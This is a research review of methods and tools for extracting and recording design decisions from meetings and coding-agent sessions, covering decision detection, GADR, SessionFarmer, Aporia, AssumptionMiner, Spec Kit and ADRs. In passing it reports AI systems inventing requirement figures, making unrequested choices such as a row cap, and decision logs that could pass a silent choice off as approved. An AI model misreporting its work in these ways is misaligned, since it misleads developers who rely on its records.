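Researchers tried to recover decisions from ordinary conversation long before coding agents existed. In *Integrating different perspectives on design rationale*, Shipman and McCall (1997) looked for ways to let design rationale, the reasons behind a design, emerge from the designers' own communication. This approach is attractive because nobody has to fill in a form. Alkadhi, Laţa and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rationale in Development Chat Messages* that developers have resisted methods that make them write up their reasons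 in a fixed structure.

Decisions are rare in developers' chat messages. Alkadhi's team studied 8,702 messages from three groups of students who were building mobile apps for companies. Only 9% of the messages discussed a problem, an option, an argument or a decision, and 10% of those contained a decision, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all messages. Two people each spent about 13 hours labelling every message by hand.

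The researchers then trained standard text classifiers on these labels. The best one found 29% of the decisions when trained and tested on a mix of all three groups' messages. It often mistook decisions for alternatives, meaning options still under consideration. For example, it mislabelled the decision "There should be only one Navigation Controller and the Rest are Views." Without the surrounding messages, a person could easily read that as a proposal too.

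Some decisions weren't in the chat. Where the students raised a problem and suggested solutions, the researchers could find the chosen solution in only 48% of cases. They suspect the groups settled many of the others face to face. A coding session can have the same gap. If our developer had agreed with the accounts team by phone on how to treat cancelled orders, the transcript would contain her instruction but not the team's reason.

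Work on meetings began with the same kind of labelling. Hsueh and Moore (2007), in *What Decisions Have You Made*, trained classifiers to find the utterances and topics in which people make decisions. Their best F-score for utterances, from a companion paper of the same year, was 0.35. Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, improved on this by treating a decision as an exchange in which somebody raises an issue, somebody proposes a resolution, somebody may restate it, and others agree. They trained one classifier for each of these parts and another to recognise the pattern they form.

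They tested it on 17 half-hour meetings in which volunteers played a company's design team. About 4% of utterances belonged to a decision. The system found 88% of the half-minute stretches that contained one, but 57% of the stretches it flagged contained none. Its F-score was 0.58, which fell to 0.52 when the researchers removed the category for agreement. Words such as "yeah" and "good" mean almost nothing by themselves, but they helped the system locate decisions. An extractor that skips short replies in a coding session would lose the same evidence.

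People also disagree about which utterances to label as part of a decision. Fernández and colleagues compared their labels with Hsueh and Moore's for the same meetings and found that Hsueh and Moore had marked only 12% of the utterances they had marked themselves. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since Hsueh and Moore started from written summaries, which seldom include a "yeah". But the two teams also sometimes disagreed about where the participants had decided something.

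Later systems added steps that a written record would need. *Real-time decision detection in multi-party dialogue* (Frampton, Huang and colleagues, 2009) adapted the method to run during a meeting. *Meeting Decision Tracker* (2022) has a second component that rewrites the utterances its detector finds so that they make sense in written minutes.

Language models can now write the clause as well as find the message, but early attempts to use them were unreliable. In *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (2025), ChatGPT had to separate the decision in a sentence from the reason for it, and it sometimes returned the whole sentence as both. Some of the 527 decision-reason pairs it extracted made no sense. The researchers also compared all the extracted decisions with each other to find contradictions, which is one way to look for reversals, but the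 extractor also needs to know which decision came later to tell which one still holds.

### GADR: drafting decision records from meetings

*GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) argues that a single prompt handles a long, untidy conversation poorly, so it divides the work of turning a meeting transcript into draft ADRs among several model calls.

GADR first translates the transcript into English if necessary. A model then lists the decisions it finds, with their reasons and any rejected alternatives. A separate step checks the list for five problems: overlapping decisions, decisions too small to deserve their own record, missing decisions, procedural remarks with no effect on the design, and items that only repeat a broader decision. The model then revises the list, and these two steps repeat up to a set number of rounds. Finally, GADR searches the web and a store of ADRs from open-source projects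 for related material, and uses it to write a fuller record of each decision.

da Silva and Gama tried this on five transcripts, four from student teams and one from a group of senior researchers planning a health project. Four experienced architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions. GADR's 17 drafts covered about 18 of them, or 78%. It tended to miss smaller ones, such as a game team's choice to reuse objects in memory rather than create new ones. The architects' list wasn't complete either, because two of the transcripts supported decisions that GADR had found and the architects hadn't listed.

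Fifteen people who had been in the meetings were more positive, agreeing with the recorded decision in 52 of their 55 ratings of individual drafts. GADR also varied less over three runs than two simpler prompts did, though its longer drafts take more effort to review.

GADR made mistakes similar to those in the CSV example, recording some tentative ideas as settled. One participant said that the team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility. In another group, GADR listed a cloud service as a rejected alternative, although the discussion had been more tentative. This may be partly because none of the five headings in the criticism step covers whether the team had settled the matter, so a well-worded suggestion could pass all of them. Da Silva and Gama suggest that future versions show the status of each decision and let users change it.

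The search for related material caused a different kind of error. The draft for the game team's network design included a requirement for 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned either number. Da Silva and Gama traced them to an unrelated project's ADR that the system had retrieved. Such a figure would be worse in a specification than a silent choice, because it might not match anything in the code either.

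### SessionFarmer: clauses that cite the conversation

SessionFarmer, which produced the test tasks discussed earlier, is a stricter example of extraction from coding sessions. An agent attempting one of these tasks can't ask the original developer anything, so the written task has to include what the developer decided without giving away the solution.

The sessions have to be filtered because the recordings link a commit to every session that was open at the time, including unrelated ones. Lu and colleagues had a model read each session alongside the commits and count the session as relevant only if the model could cite particular messages or edits that had led to the changes. A matching file name wasn't enough. The model judged each pairing of a session with a group of commits three times, and all three verdicts had to be positive. It rejected 578 of 2,572 pairings outright, more than a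 fifth.

Two further model calls divided the commits into "work episodes", each with one goal, and SessionFarmer kept an episode only if both calls chose the same start and end. It also kept the complete transcript of every relevant session, not just the part between the first and last commits, because developers often discuss a plan or set a limit before they commit anything.

A model in the role of Task Author then reads the transcripts and the code from before and after the work. It writes a flat list of up to 20 numbered clauses, each with the IDs of the conversation events that support it, so a reader can find the source. Every clause must be based on either an instruction from the developer or an agent's proposal that the developer explicitly approved. If a clause comes from an approved plan, the model must cite both the plan and the approval where both are necessary. It also notes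 what it left out or treated as superseded, and why.

The finished code can be used to confirm that the agent completed something the developer asked for, but it can't be the source of a clause. This rule would keep the 10,000-row cap out of our developer's specification, but it wouldn't alert her to the cap. A team that borrows the method would need to add a list of open questions for choices that appear only in the code.

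Lu and colleagues describe the clauses as atomic, but some contain several conditions. In the task about a website's list of posts, one clause requires that every entry links to its post, that each tag has its own link, that no link sits inside another, and that the links work without JavaScript click handling. A developer reviewing that clause has four conditions to approve or dispute, and an agent could satisfy three of them but fail the fourth.

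A second model, from a different company, checks the draft. It receives the transcripts and the code, with instructions to treat the author's explanations as claims to verify. It looks for clauses that the conversation doesn't support, missing requirements that are still in force, later changes that the author ignored, and wording that would force one particular implementation. It can accept the draft, return it with comments, or stop because essential evidence is missing, but it can't rewrite anything. The author may revise at most twice, and SessionFarmer discards the task if the third version fails.

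Of 336 drafts for the public set, 27 failed in this way. Writing, revising and validating took about 1.1 million tokens per draft, by the paper's counts. About three quarters of those tokens were text that a model had already processed and could reread from a cache.

### How much the extraction recovered

Lu and colleagues tested how much of the conversation the author needs by having it write some of the public tasks again from less evidence. They used all 34 tasks that spanned several sessions and 20 that had only one. For each task, they separately listed the requirements still in force at the end, 721 in total across all tasks, and measured how many of these each new version fully covered.

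| What the author could read | Tasks with several sessions | Tasks with one session |
|---|---|---|
| The first message | 26% | 49% |
| The first session | 54% | 78% (the whole conversation) |
| Every relevant session | 75% | 78% |

A specification written from the opening request would therefore have missed about half of the requirements in the simpler tasks and about three quarters in the other tasks. For work that continued into another session, the later conversations raised coverage by 21 percentage points. An extractor that reads only one transcript because it has no record of the other sessions would lose that added coverage.

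Even with the full transcripts, the author partly covered another 10% of the requirements and missed 15% in the tasks with several sessions. The researchers say this is because they graded strictly when a clause paraphrased only part of a requirement, and because their lists included questions unrelated to coding that the author had left out on purpose. Strict grading could explain the partly covered requirements, but the deliberate omissions would have to explain much of the 15%. Any other missed requirements are decisions the author lost.

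Running the extraction again would probably not close the gap. The researchers checked the original versions of the same tasks against the same lists and got almost identical results. Of the 205 requirements that the new versions didn't fully cover, the originals had also failed to cover 183. Because the author missed mostly the same requirements each time, a team would need a different kind of check to find them, such as asking the developer.

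The lists came from the transcripts and the finished code, so they can't include anything a developer wanted but never typed. They may also be weaker on decisions that leave no trace in the code, such as our developer's billing exclusion.

### What the original engineers accepted

Lu and colleagues also asked engineers to judge the results, using the separate set of tasks from a company's private repository. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed a random sample of 28 tasks, with two engineers reading each one, for a total of 56 reviews. They stopped four reviews early because they disagreed with SessionFarmer's choice of sessions or with where it had placed the start and end of the work. In the other 52, they always accepted the written task, rating it an exact match in 44 reviews (84.6%) and acceptable but not exact in eight.

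These are 52 reviews rather than 52 different tasks, all from one repository. Even so, complete acceptance looks hard to reconcile with an extraction that fully covers only 75% to 78% of the requirements.

Our developer's session shows how both can be true. Four of her decisions are in force at the end. Suppose the extractor writes accurate clauses for the export, the background job and the marked cancelled orders but omits the billing exclusion, so coverage is 75%. If asked whether the text describes what she wanted, she could say yes because all three clauses are correct. As with a compaction summary, she would notice the omission only if she remembered stating the exclusion.

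The coverage test checked each requirement on a list separately, and a partial match didn't count as full coverage. The engineers judged each text as a whole and could accept it with small differences, as they did in eight reviews. GADR's results were similar. The participants agreed with nearly every draft, but the architects could name about five decisions that had no draft.

The two tests also used different material. The 75% comes from public tasks that all spanned several sessions, while only about one in seven of the company's tasks did. The company's written tasks were shorter, with a median of 203 words compared with 347.5, so there may have been less to leave out. The engineers who disagreed about the choice of sessions never reached the written task, so any errors caused by a wrong choice are missing from the 52.

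The audit is therefore good evidence of fidelity, at least in that company's repository, because the people who had done the work recognised what SessionFarmer recorded. It is weaker evidence of coverage, which a developer could test by writing down the decisions she remembers before reading the extracted text, and then comparing the two.

### The finished code as a check

SessionFarmer can use the final code, which someone extracting decisions during a session doesn't yet have. It selects only goals that the code achieves. The author can check the code to see which of the discussed behaviours the agent built, and the validator checks the draft against the same code. If a transcript contains one instruction to exclude cancelled orders and another to mark them, and the finished export marks them, the code is a strong hint that the exclusion no longer applies.

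This check still misses some errors. After the validator had accepted the public tasks, Lu and colleagues had another model write tests for them and dropped 18 of 275 because the finished code conflicted with the written task. In these cases, either the written task misstated the conversation or the agent hadn't built what the developer asked for. The researchers could discard such tasks, but a team documenting its own software would have to find out whether the written task or the code was wrong.

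In a live session, the code is unfinished and the developer may still change her mind. An extractor that stopped just after our developer's first instruction would correctly write that the export leaves out cancelled orders. That clause would match the code at that point, and a validator would accept it. It would become false when she compared the export with the accounts and changed her mind.

Missing code is also harder to interpret before the work ends. If the user has approved a background job and the repository doesn't contain one, the agent may not have started it yet, or it may have lost the decision during compaction. The transcript might not show which, but in a live session the extractor can still ask the user.

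## Having the agent ask for decisions and record them as they are made

An agent can ask the developer for a decision while they are working together and record her answer immediately, so nobody has to find it in a transcript later. Suppose our developer's agent had asked, "Should the export stop at 10,000 rows?" before writing the row cap. If her shop has 40,000 orders, she would have said no, and the record would contain her decision instead of an open question.

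A question like this identifies the choice and supplies the wording for the record, and her answer confirms it. Even a bare "yes" makes sense later if it is stored next to its question. However, the method misses any choice that the agent doesn't ask about, and every question takes up some of the developer's attention.

### Aporia: a question, an entry and a test

Kasibatla and colleagues built Aporia, a VS Code extension, to study this way of working. The user types a goal, and Aporia responds with yes/no design questions, five at a time. When the user opens a question, Aporia shows an argument for each answer, along with links to the relevant code. The user can answer, add a comment or dismiss the question.

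Each answer becomes an entry in the Decision Bank, a list that stays visible beside the code. Users can edit or revoke entries and add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. In the paper's example, Aporia instead asks the conference organiser who overlooked a choice in a long plan, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" He answers yes. The question also reminds him that he wants to hide authors' names from reviewers, so he adds that in the comment.

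Three Claude Code agents divide the work. The questioner writes the questions and the arguments for each answer. The planner turns each decision into its own suite of automated tests. When the user is satisfied with the list of decisions, the implementer changes the code and Aporia runs the tests. Aporia words each entry in the list like the question that produced it and displays the question again above the tests, so a user can trace a test back to the decision behind it.

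Our developer decided to include cancelled orders but mark them, so the planner could write a test that exports one cancelled order and checks for the mark. Her instruction about the billing module doesn't fit this scheme, because it limits what the agent works on rather than how the export behaves. Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge that Aporia can capture only decisions with testable behaviour. Scope exclusions like this, which compaction summaries often drop, would therefore need a different kind of entry.

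### What 14 programmers did with it

Kasibatla's team compared Aporia with ordinary Claude Code in a study of six professional engineers and eight students. Each participant added two features to a small conference-management website, one with each tool, and had 25 minutes per feature. One feature controlled who could see each part of a paper's page, and the other gave organisers a ranked list of eligible reviewers. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any difference should come from the way of working rather than the model.

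Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 2.99 times as many decisions overall. The first figure mostly reflects how the tools work, since Claude Code asks questions only occasionally. The overall figure is more informative because it includes instructions that participants gave without being asked. However, the researchers had to divide the messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand, which they note involved some judgement.

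After each task, participants described from memory the policies they thought their code enforced, such as which users could read a review. The researchers then compared these descriptions with the code.

| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies described, average per person | 10.93 | 10.43 |
| Described policies that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code that the description left out, average per person | 1.71 | 2.57 |

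One participant, for instance, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper itself. The percentages work out to about one such error for every two people with Aporia and slightly more than one per person with Claude Code. After adjusting for task and task order, the researchers estimate that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia. With so few participants, the plausible range is wide, from 45% to 92%. The difference in policies left out wasn't statistically significant.

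These results suggest that Aporia's users better understood what they had built. They don't establish that the software was closer to what those users wanted, because a person can accurately describe a policy they accepted without much thought.

Participants rated the Decision Bank most useful, at 4.4 out of 5, and ten said it helped them keep track of their decisions. The questions scored 4.1. Nine participants said the questions raised points they hadn't considered, but four found some of them irrelevant. One of those four complained at one point that the questions were too detailed and at another that they were too obvious.

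The tests received only 3.3, and 11 of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with them. Some used the test names as a list of things to try by hand. Participants could take in the Decision Bank at a glance, but they found the tests too long to read closely, even with a short comment summarising each one. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to use tests as the readable record.

### Answers given too early

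Aporia asks its questions before it writes any code, when the user may not know the answers yet. Our developer didn't learn that she needed cancelled orders until she compared an export with the accounts. If the agent had asked her at the start, she would probably have told it to leave them out, and it would have recorded a sincere answer that later became wrong.

She could correct that entry in the Decision Bank, and three participants did edit decisions during the study. Changing the goal was harder. Three participants had difficulty redirecting Aporia partway through a task, and two preferred the more streamlined flow of a conventional agent. Kasibatla and colleagues call this problem "premature commitment" and conclude that a tool that asks early also needs ways to revisit decisions later. One of their ideas is for Aporia to ask the user when it notices a mistake in a test it has written.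 It sometimes left such tests alone, in case a change would misrepresent the user's intent.

An edit also overwrites the earlier choice, which supersession would preserve. Some participants wanted to be able to look back through a history of their goals. Since Kasibatla's team designed Aporia for one design session and each task lasted less than half an hour, the study can't show how well a Decision Bank would work over weeks of changes.

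### Listing the choices the agent has already made

A question asked before coding can miss choices that arise only when the agent writes the code, such as the row cap. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) instead has a model write code from a request, then prompts it to list every design choice in the code that the request didn't require, along with a realistic alternative to each.

To count as an implicit assumption, a choice must meet three conditions. The request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. The row cap meets all three. AssumptionMiner might record it like this:

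| Field | Invented entry for the row cap |
|---|---|
| Identifier and category | A1, performance |
| Description | The export stops at 10,000 rows. |
| Rationale | A limit keeps memory use low. |
| Alternatives | No limit; several smaller files |
| Code reference | The lines that apply the cap |
| Confidence and severity | 0.9, high |

The other five categories are input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data) and security. The developer reviews the records as cards beside the code and can confirm one, edit it or pick an alternative. The record format has no field for the developer's response, so a team that wants to keep the records as decisions would have to add one.

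Wu tested the method on 180 short programming tasks with 676 listed assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task for programs of about 11 lines. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816 when a match only had to be in the right category, and 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision. The stricter score is more relevant to our developer because she needs to know about the row cap, not just that the code contains some choice about performance.

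GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, and people checked only the 109 assumptions in 30 of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.806 on the strict measure, but Wu treats that result with caution because the model was compared with its own lists. Some of the errors could also mislead a reader. In one example, the list included a one-hour expiry for login tokens, but the code had no expiry, so a developer who approved that record would be approving a security measure that didn't exist.

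In a preliminary test on the 30 tasks, Wu also had a model write the questions it would ask before coding. These questions matched the choices in the code less well (F1 of 0.37) than AssumptionMiner's list did (0.59). This suggests that asking in advance doesn't replace checking the finished code for silent choices. The lower score doesn't mean the questions were bad, since a question about something the code never settled can still be useful.

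When a developer changes an assumption, AssumptionMiner rewrites only the code linked to it. In Wu's tests, this produced smaller edits than the alternatives, averaging 24% of the code's length compared with 31% when a model edited the whole program in place. But only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled, while every program from the other methods did. Most failures occurred because changing one assumption broke code linked to another. Entries in a specification can depend on each other in the same way, so a developer who revises one may need to check others.

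### Pail and the problem of too much information

Pail, an earlier system that influenced Aporia, shows questions, confirmed decisions and choices the model made without asking together on the screen. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues developed it after five students had spent up to six weeks building small programs with ChatGPT and Claude (*Beyond Code Generation*, 2025). The students found that design decisions were hard to locate again in the chat history, and that the models became less likely to take them into account.

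Pail adds a panel beside the chat and the code, with four lists: design questions and goals, requirements the user has confirmed, decisions the model made without confirmation, and terms that should mean the same thing to the user and the model. A separate agent updates the lists as the conversation continues. Each item comes with a reason and two or three alternatives, and a "Try" button applies an alternative to the program.

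In the paper's example, a parent building a reading game finds drag-and-drop control among the unconfirmed decisions. Her child isn't used to it, so she tries tapping instead. Pail changes the game and moves the choice to the confirmed requirements. This is quick, but a user can try an option without having decided on it. In the researchers' study, participants treated successive versions of their programs as disposable sketches. A record that counts every trial as an approval would include requirements that the user only wanted to try.

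Ten of the 11 participants found the panel useful, and eight appreciated being able to scan the decisions made so far. Yet nearly all commented on information overload. They could read the panel comfortably when they stopped to do so, but felt overloaded when a click changed the code, the chat and the lists all at once. One participant said of the questions, "I'm not gonna read it every time." Participants also made little use of the explanations Pail offered, because they found it easier to try an alternative and saw little reason to trust what Pail told them.

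The participants also sometimes reconsidered their goals aloud to the interviewer without typing anything to Pail. One wondered whether a bar chart could convince anyone that air conditioning affects the climate. Even an agent that updates its lists promptly will miss changes of mind that users don't tell it about.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues encouraged participants to use the panel, so their study is better evidence of these difficulties than of Pail's benefits. Kasibatla's team responded to the overload by organising everything around one list of decisions. They also limited the number of questions displayed, after pilot users felt overwhelmed when there were many and had nothing to do when there were too few.

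### Spec Kit's clarify step

GitHub Spec Kit sets a stricter limit. In its clarify step, the agent looks for gaps in a draft specification and asks at most five questions, according to SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, a copy of the step's instruction file. The agent should normally run this step before planning the implementation. If the user chooses to skip it, the agent may continue but must give a warning, according to another copy, SkillsCat's *speckit.clarify*.

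With skills.sh's *speckit clarify*, the agent ranks unresolved topics by likely impact times uncertainty. It leaves out style and most implementation details, and asks about the remaining topics one at a time. For a multiple-choice question, it puts a recommended option at the top with a short reason. It bases the recommendation on common practice, risk and any goals already in the spec.

The agent writes each accepted answer into the spec before it continues. In SharedContext's copy of *speckit clarify*, the agent records the question and final answer on a single line under a "Clarifications" heading with the day's date. In Tessl's adapted version, the agent also updates the section that the answer affects, so an answer about an unusual case goes under error handling. The agent saves the file after every answer in case the conversation loses its context, and checks that no earlier statement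 contradicts the new one.

This timing saves the answers almost immediately, so if compaction happened after the third question, the first three answers would already be in a file. The answers would also help expose the row cap, even though the agent wrote the cap after asking its questions. If the agent asked how many orders an export must handle and our developer answered 40,000, the spec would contain that number, and a reviewer could see that the cap is too low without reading the conversation.

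Her reversal about cancelled orders, however, would come after the step had ended, as would some additions and exclusions. The limit of five may also leave some gaps open. Tessl's version reports these at the end as deferred or outstanding, so readers at least know the spec is incomplete.

Developers also share smaller "skills", files of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. One from the security company Trail of Bits tells the agent to wait for answers to essential questions before it edits anything. If the user wants to go ahead without answering, the agent lists its assumptions and asks for confirmation. Once it has its answers, it restates the requirements in one to three sentences. That summary would make a good draft entry, but it stays in the chat unless somebody saves it.

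Like Spec Kit, other skills favor asking one question at a time. skills.sh's *spec kit clarify* warns that asking several at once produces shallow answers, and Tessl's *One Question at a Time* gives a similar reason. Aporia's use of five at a time doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its users could open the questions in any order and answer each with a click. In a chat, a user has to answer all five in one reply and can easily miss one.

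### The costs of asking

Questions interrupt the work, and for a small job they could take longer than the job itself. In the logs of Cursor and Copilot users discussed earlier, the median session had three messages, so five questions would more than double the length of a typical conversation. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* includes the clarify step in its full path for production work but not in its shorter path for smaller features. Many of Aporia's participants wanted its questions when they were uncertain or the task was critical, but preferred a conventional agent for small edits or clear goals.

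Despite Aporia's interruptions, participants reported similar mental demand, effort and frustration with both tools, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But a study of 14 people could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks with many decisions to make, so someone fixing a typo might find the same questions much more annoying.

Questions can also influence the answers. One participant in the Aporia study saw that the existing code limited each paper to three reviewers and agreed to keep the limit, though they said they would normally have answered no. They may have been responding sensibly to new information, but their answer may also have made an old, unstated choice look deliberate. Spec Kit's recommended options carry the same risk. If common practice were to leave cancelled orders out of exports, the agent might recommend that,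 and our developer would have no reason to object until she opened the accounts.

Users sometimes approve without thinking. Another Aporia participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. They also added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website stored no information about mentoring or funding. Asking users to approve a plan has a similar weakness. A participant who had used Claude Code realised during the survey that they hadn't been careful enough when approving its plan. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) relies on the user to critique the generated documents at each checkpoint, and a user who is tired of answering questions may not do this well.

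A list of approved decisions doesn't show whether the user considered each one or agreed hastily. Storing the question helps, because a reviewer can at least see what the user agreed to. Spec Kit's clarify step records the question and final answer on one line, but the format has no place to note that the agent recommended that answer. With that note, a colleague could better judge whether to ask the developer again before relying on a decision such as the row cap.

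## Decision records, commit messages and saved transcripts

Once our developer has confirmed that the export runs as a background job, somebody has to record that decision where a colleague will find it. The team can record it in its own file, write it in the message of the commit that adds the job, or save the whole conversation and link the code to it. All three work well enough at first, but they differ much more after she changes her mind.

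### Architecture decision records

The programmer Michael Nygard set out the ADR format in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the website of the software company Cognitect. He was concerned that someone who joins a project and finds an old, unexplained decision might accept it or change it blindly. A team that accepts decisions blindly too often becomes afraid to change anything, while changing one blindly can damage something it was protecting. Nygard also believed that teams never keep large documents up to date, so he proposed a numbered text file for each decision, one or two pages long and stored with the code.

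A decision record has five parts. The title is a short noun phrase, and the context describes the circumstances in neutral language. The decision is a full sentence beginning "We will". The status is "proposed" until the people concerned agree and "accepted" afterwards, and a later record can change it to "deprecated" or "superseded". The consequences include the drawbacks.

When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file, marks it as superseded, adds a reference to the replacement and never reuses its number. Once a record is accepted, the team changes only its status and leaves the text as written. Nygard keeps old decisions because people still benefit from knowing what they were.

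A fuller template, MADR, builds on this format. Olaf Zimmermann, one of its creators, explains each part in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (ZIO, 2022). MADR adds the options the team considered, with arguments for and against each, and an optional section on how the team will confirm that the software follows the decision. Optional fields name the people who decided and those they consulted, which would help a colleague judge how much authority our developer's "fine" carried. The status field can also mark a decision as "Rejected", but the field is optional, and a team that omits it needs another way to mark a record as superseded.

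Nygard meant ADRs for "architecturally significant" decisions, which affect things like a system's structure, dependencies or interfaces. The background job qualifies, but marking cancelled orders probably doesn't, and neither does a billing exclusion that lasts for one change. The A in MADR originally stood for "Architectural", but *Markdown Any Decision Records* now extends the format to any important decision. Our developer could then write a file for each of her four decisions, but that is a lot of documentation for one CSV export.

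The shorter template is easier to write. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, had 33 software engineering students document one decision with each template, a week apart, with about half starting on each. Nygard's template had a median overall score of about 0.8 out of 1, and MADR had 0.7. Half of the score depended on how long the students took, how often they consulted the instructions and how objective they found the template. The comprehension part tested only whether they could identify the main sections. The study therefore compared the effort of writing a record and didn't test which template would help a colleague more a year later. Several students thought MADR explained the reasons for a decision better, although it took longer to fill in.

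### A record and its replacement

Suppose the team accepts the background job as ADR 4. Three months later, our developer has noticed that even the largest export takes only a few seconds, and staff keep asking her where their files are. She tells the agent to switch to a direct download. In Nygard's format, the two records could look like this:

| Part | ADR 4 | ADR 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Background job for order exports | Direct download for order exports |
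| Status | Superseded by ADR 9 | Accepted; replaces ADR 4 |
| Context | A large export may keep the browser waiting until the connection fails. | In three months of use, the longest export took six seconds. Staff often couldn't find the finished file. |
| Decision | We will prepare the order export in a background job. | We will send the order export straight to the browser. |
| Consequences | Staff can keep working during an export. They need a page where they can collect the file. | Staff get the file at once, and we can remove the collection page. If exports grow much larger, the connection may fail. |

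The team changes only the status of ADR 4, which now points to ADR 9. A colleague who opens ADR 4 can find the newer decision, and anyone reading ADR 9 can find out why the team once did something else. ADR 9 also mentions the old risk, which may help the team recognise when to reconsider.

Marking ADR 4 isn't always enough. ADR 5 might say, "We will email staff when their export is ready." This makes no sense with a direct download, but nobody mentioned email when they reversed ADR 4. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer's *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) would call ADR 4 a premise of ADR 5, because reversing ADR 4 should make the team review ADR 5.

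The researchers collected 1,060 architecture decision records (ADRs) from 36 open-source repositories and had two language models identify the premises of 60 of them. These two models agreed on how 58 premises appeared in the later record. Of these, 16 were implicit, meaning that the later record didn't refer to the earlier one, so searching for "ADR 4" would miss them. Matching the words in titles found only two of the 16. Overall, the best language models tested had F1 scores of about 0.80, compared with 0.47 for word matching. An agent could use this method to suggest records for review whenever somebody reverses a decision, although between a fifth and a third of the stronger models' suggestions were wrong.

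Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three records still marked accepted after the team had reversed the decision. They looked for unlinked ones in just 30 of the 66 cases where a team had superseded an ADR, so there may be more, but the problem seems uncommon in these projects.

### How open-source projects use ADRs

*Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found that few projects on GitHub kept ADRs, although the number was rising every year. About half of the repositories with ADRs had between one and five, which the researchers took as a sign that teams had tried the idea without fully adopting it. Most used Nygard's template.

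*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) uses a final set of 921 repositories. They were found by searching for Markdown files containing the word "decision" in paths with words such as "adr" or "design", then checking the results by hand. A project that keeps its decisions in a wiki would not appear.

*Architecture Decision Records* (Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,800 ADRs in the same 921 repositories, about six each. Some 63% were already "accepted" when somebody added them, which the researchers see as a weakness because such a record skips the deliberation it should capture. This matters less if the user deliberated with an agent and confirmed the wording before the agent saved the file, but the user's colleagues still never see a proposal they could dispute. The study also found mostly small correlations between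 ADR use and measures of project quality, such as how quickly a team resolves issues, so it offers little evidence that keeping ADRs improves the software.

ADR statuses are often incomplete. Of the 1,060 ADRs that Sandulu and colleagues collected, 572 were accepted and 283 had no status that their program could read. They counted 66 as superseded, including seven that they identified from links between records because the status didn't show it.

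Superseded records make up only 6% of that collection, while reversals accounted for more than a quarter of what later sessions did in the multi-session coding tasks discussed earlier. The two figures measure different things, and architectural decisions may last longer than details such as how to treat cancelled orders. Some teams may also change their minds without writing a new record.

### Why earlier methods were little used

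ADRs are a light version of an older idea. The planning theorist Horst Rittel developed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), in which designers write down each issue, the positions people take on it and the arguments for and against each position. A later method, Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), also records the criteria for choosing between options. For the CSV export, the question would be how the file reaches the user. The options would be a direct download and a background job, and the criteria might include reliability and waiting time. The designers would then assess each option against each criterion. The discussion doesn't produce this structure, so somebody has to build it alongside the product.

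In *Design Rationale* (2006), Horner and Atwood asked why so many more papers described systems for recording design reasons than described successes. Part of their answer is that designers see little reason to stop and explain routine work, and when something goes wrong, they need to focus on the problem. They also settle many questions in informal conversations, where recording the reasons isn't practical. Even a conscientious designer can't tell whether an entry will be useful, because someone may read it years later with a different question.

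The usual explanation for the lack of adoption is that the people who do the work aren't the ones who benefit. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) makes this argument about software for groups in general (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work). One of its examples is a program that schedules meetings automatically. The manager who calls the meeting saves time, but the program works only if all the subordinates keep electronic calendars, which many of them wouldn't otherwise do. Like those subordinates, a designer who records her reasons spends time for someone else's benefit, in her case a later maintainer she may never meet. Grudin's preferred remedy is to make sure that every user benefits directly, which includes reducing the extra work as far as possible.

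Coding agents could help with both. An agent can draft the record, either during the session or from a transcript, as da Silva and Gama did with meetings. Developers also have their own reason to want the record, because their next session will start without the current conversation. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics, several of whom named documenting decisions as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. The group also described ADRs as a memory for agents between sessions. This was a single 90-minute discussion at a conference, and nobody measured how good the records were.

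Some fields don't seem to have adopted the habit of recording decisions. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several standard files for research software repositories and describes the decision log as the rarest of them and the most valuable for work with agents.

*Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) recommends telling the agent to keep a file explaining what it did, how and why, but warns developers that they remain responsible for its accuracy. Someone still has to check the log, because it could easily present a choice the agent made silently, such as the 10,000-row cap, as if it were an approved decision.

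### Putting decisions in commit messages

Stetsenko proposes a smaller unit than the ADR. His format, Lore, puts the reasoning that a commit usually loses into the commit message itself, using Git's "trailers", which are labelled lines at the end of a message that software can search. The first line states why the developer made the change, and a short paragraph gives the background. If our developer committed her export at the end of the original session, the message could be:

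```
Let staff export orders that agree with the accounts

The first version left out cancelled orders, and its totals did
not match the accounts. This version includes and marks them.

Constraint: This change must not modify the billing module
Rejected: Leave out cancelled orders | totals did not match
Rejected: Direct download | connection may fail on large exports
Confidence: medium
Directive: Keep the mark on cancelled orders
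Not-tested: Exports of more than 10,000 orders
```

The other trailers record what the developer tested, how much of the system the change could affect, how easily someone could undo it, and which earlier commits are related. All of them are optional. Before an agent edits a file, it can run a Lore command that loads the decisions from that file's history.

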